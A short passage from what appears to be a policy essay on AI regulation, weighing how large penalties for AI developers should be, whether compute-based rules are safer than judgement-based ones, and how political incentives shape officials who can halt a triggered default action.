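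The penalties would have to exceed what a company could gain by breaking the rules. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with a leading developer's revenue. But a government could abuse heavier penalties to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project considers rules about computing safer than rules that depend on an assessor's judgement, because it is easier to tell when an official has applied them unfairly. The system above uses rules about computing for its costliest actions, but the committee still has to decide when those rules apply.

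The official who can stop a default action is another weak point. Written reasons for stopping it will embarrass the official only if journalists, legislators or voters care about them. Chatham House concluded in its final report on famine warning that governments act early when they expect a political reward for doing so and a penalty for failing to. An AI trigger would depend on the same political incentives.
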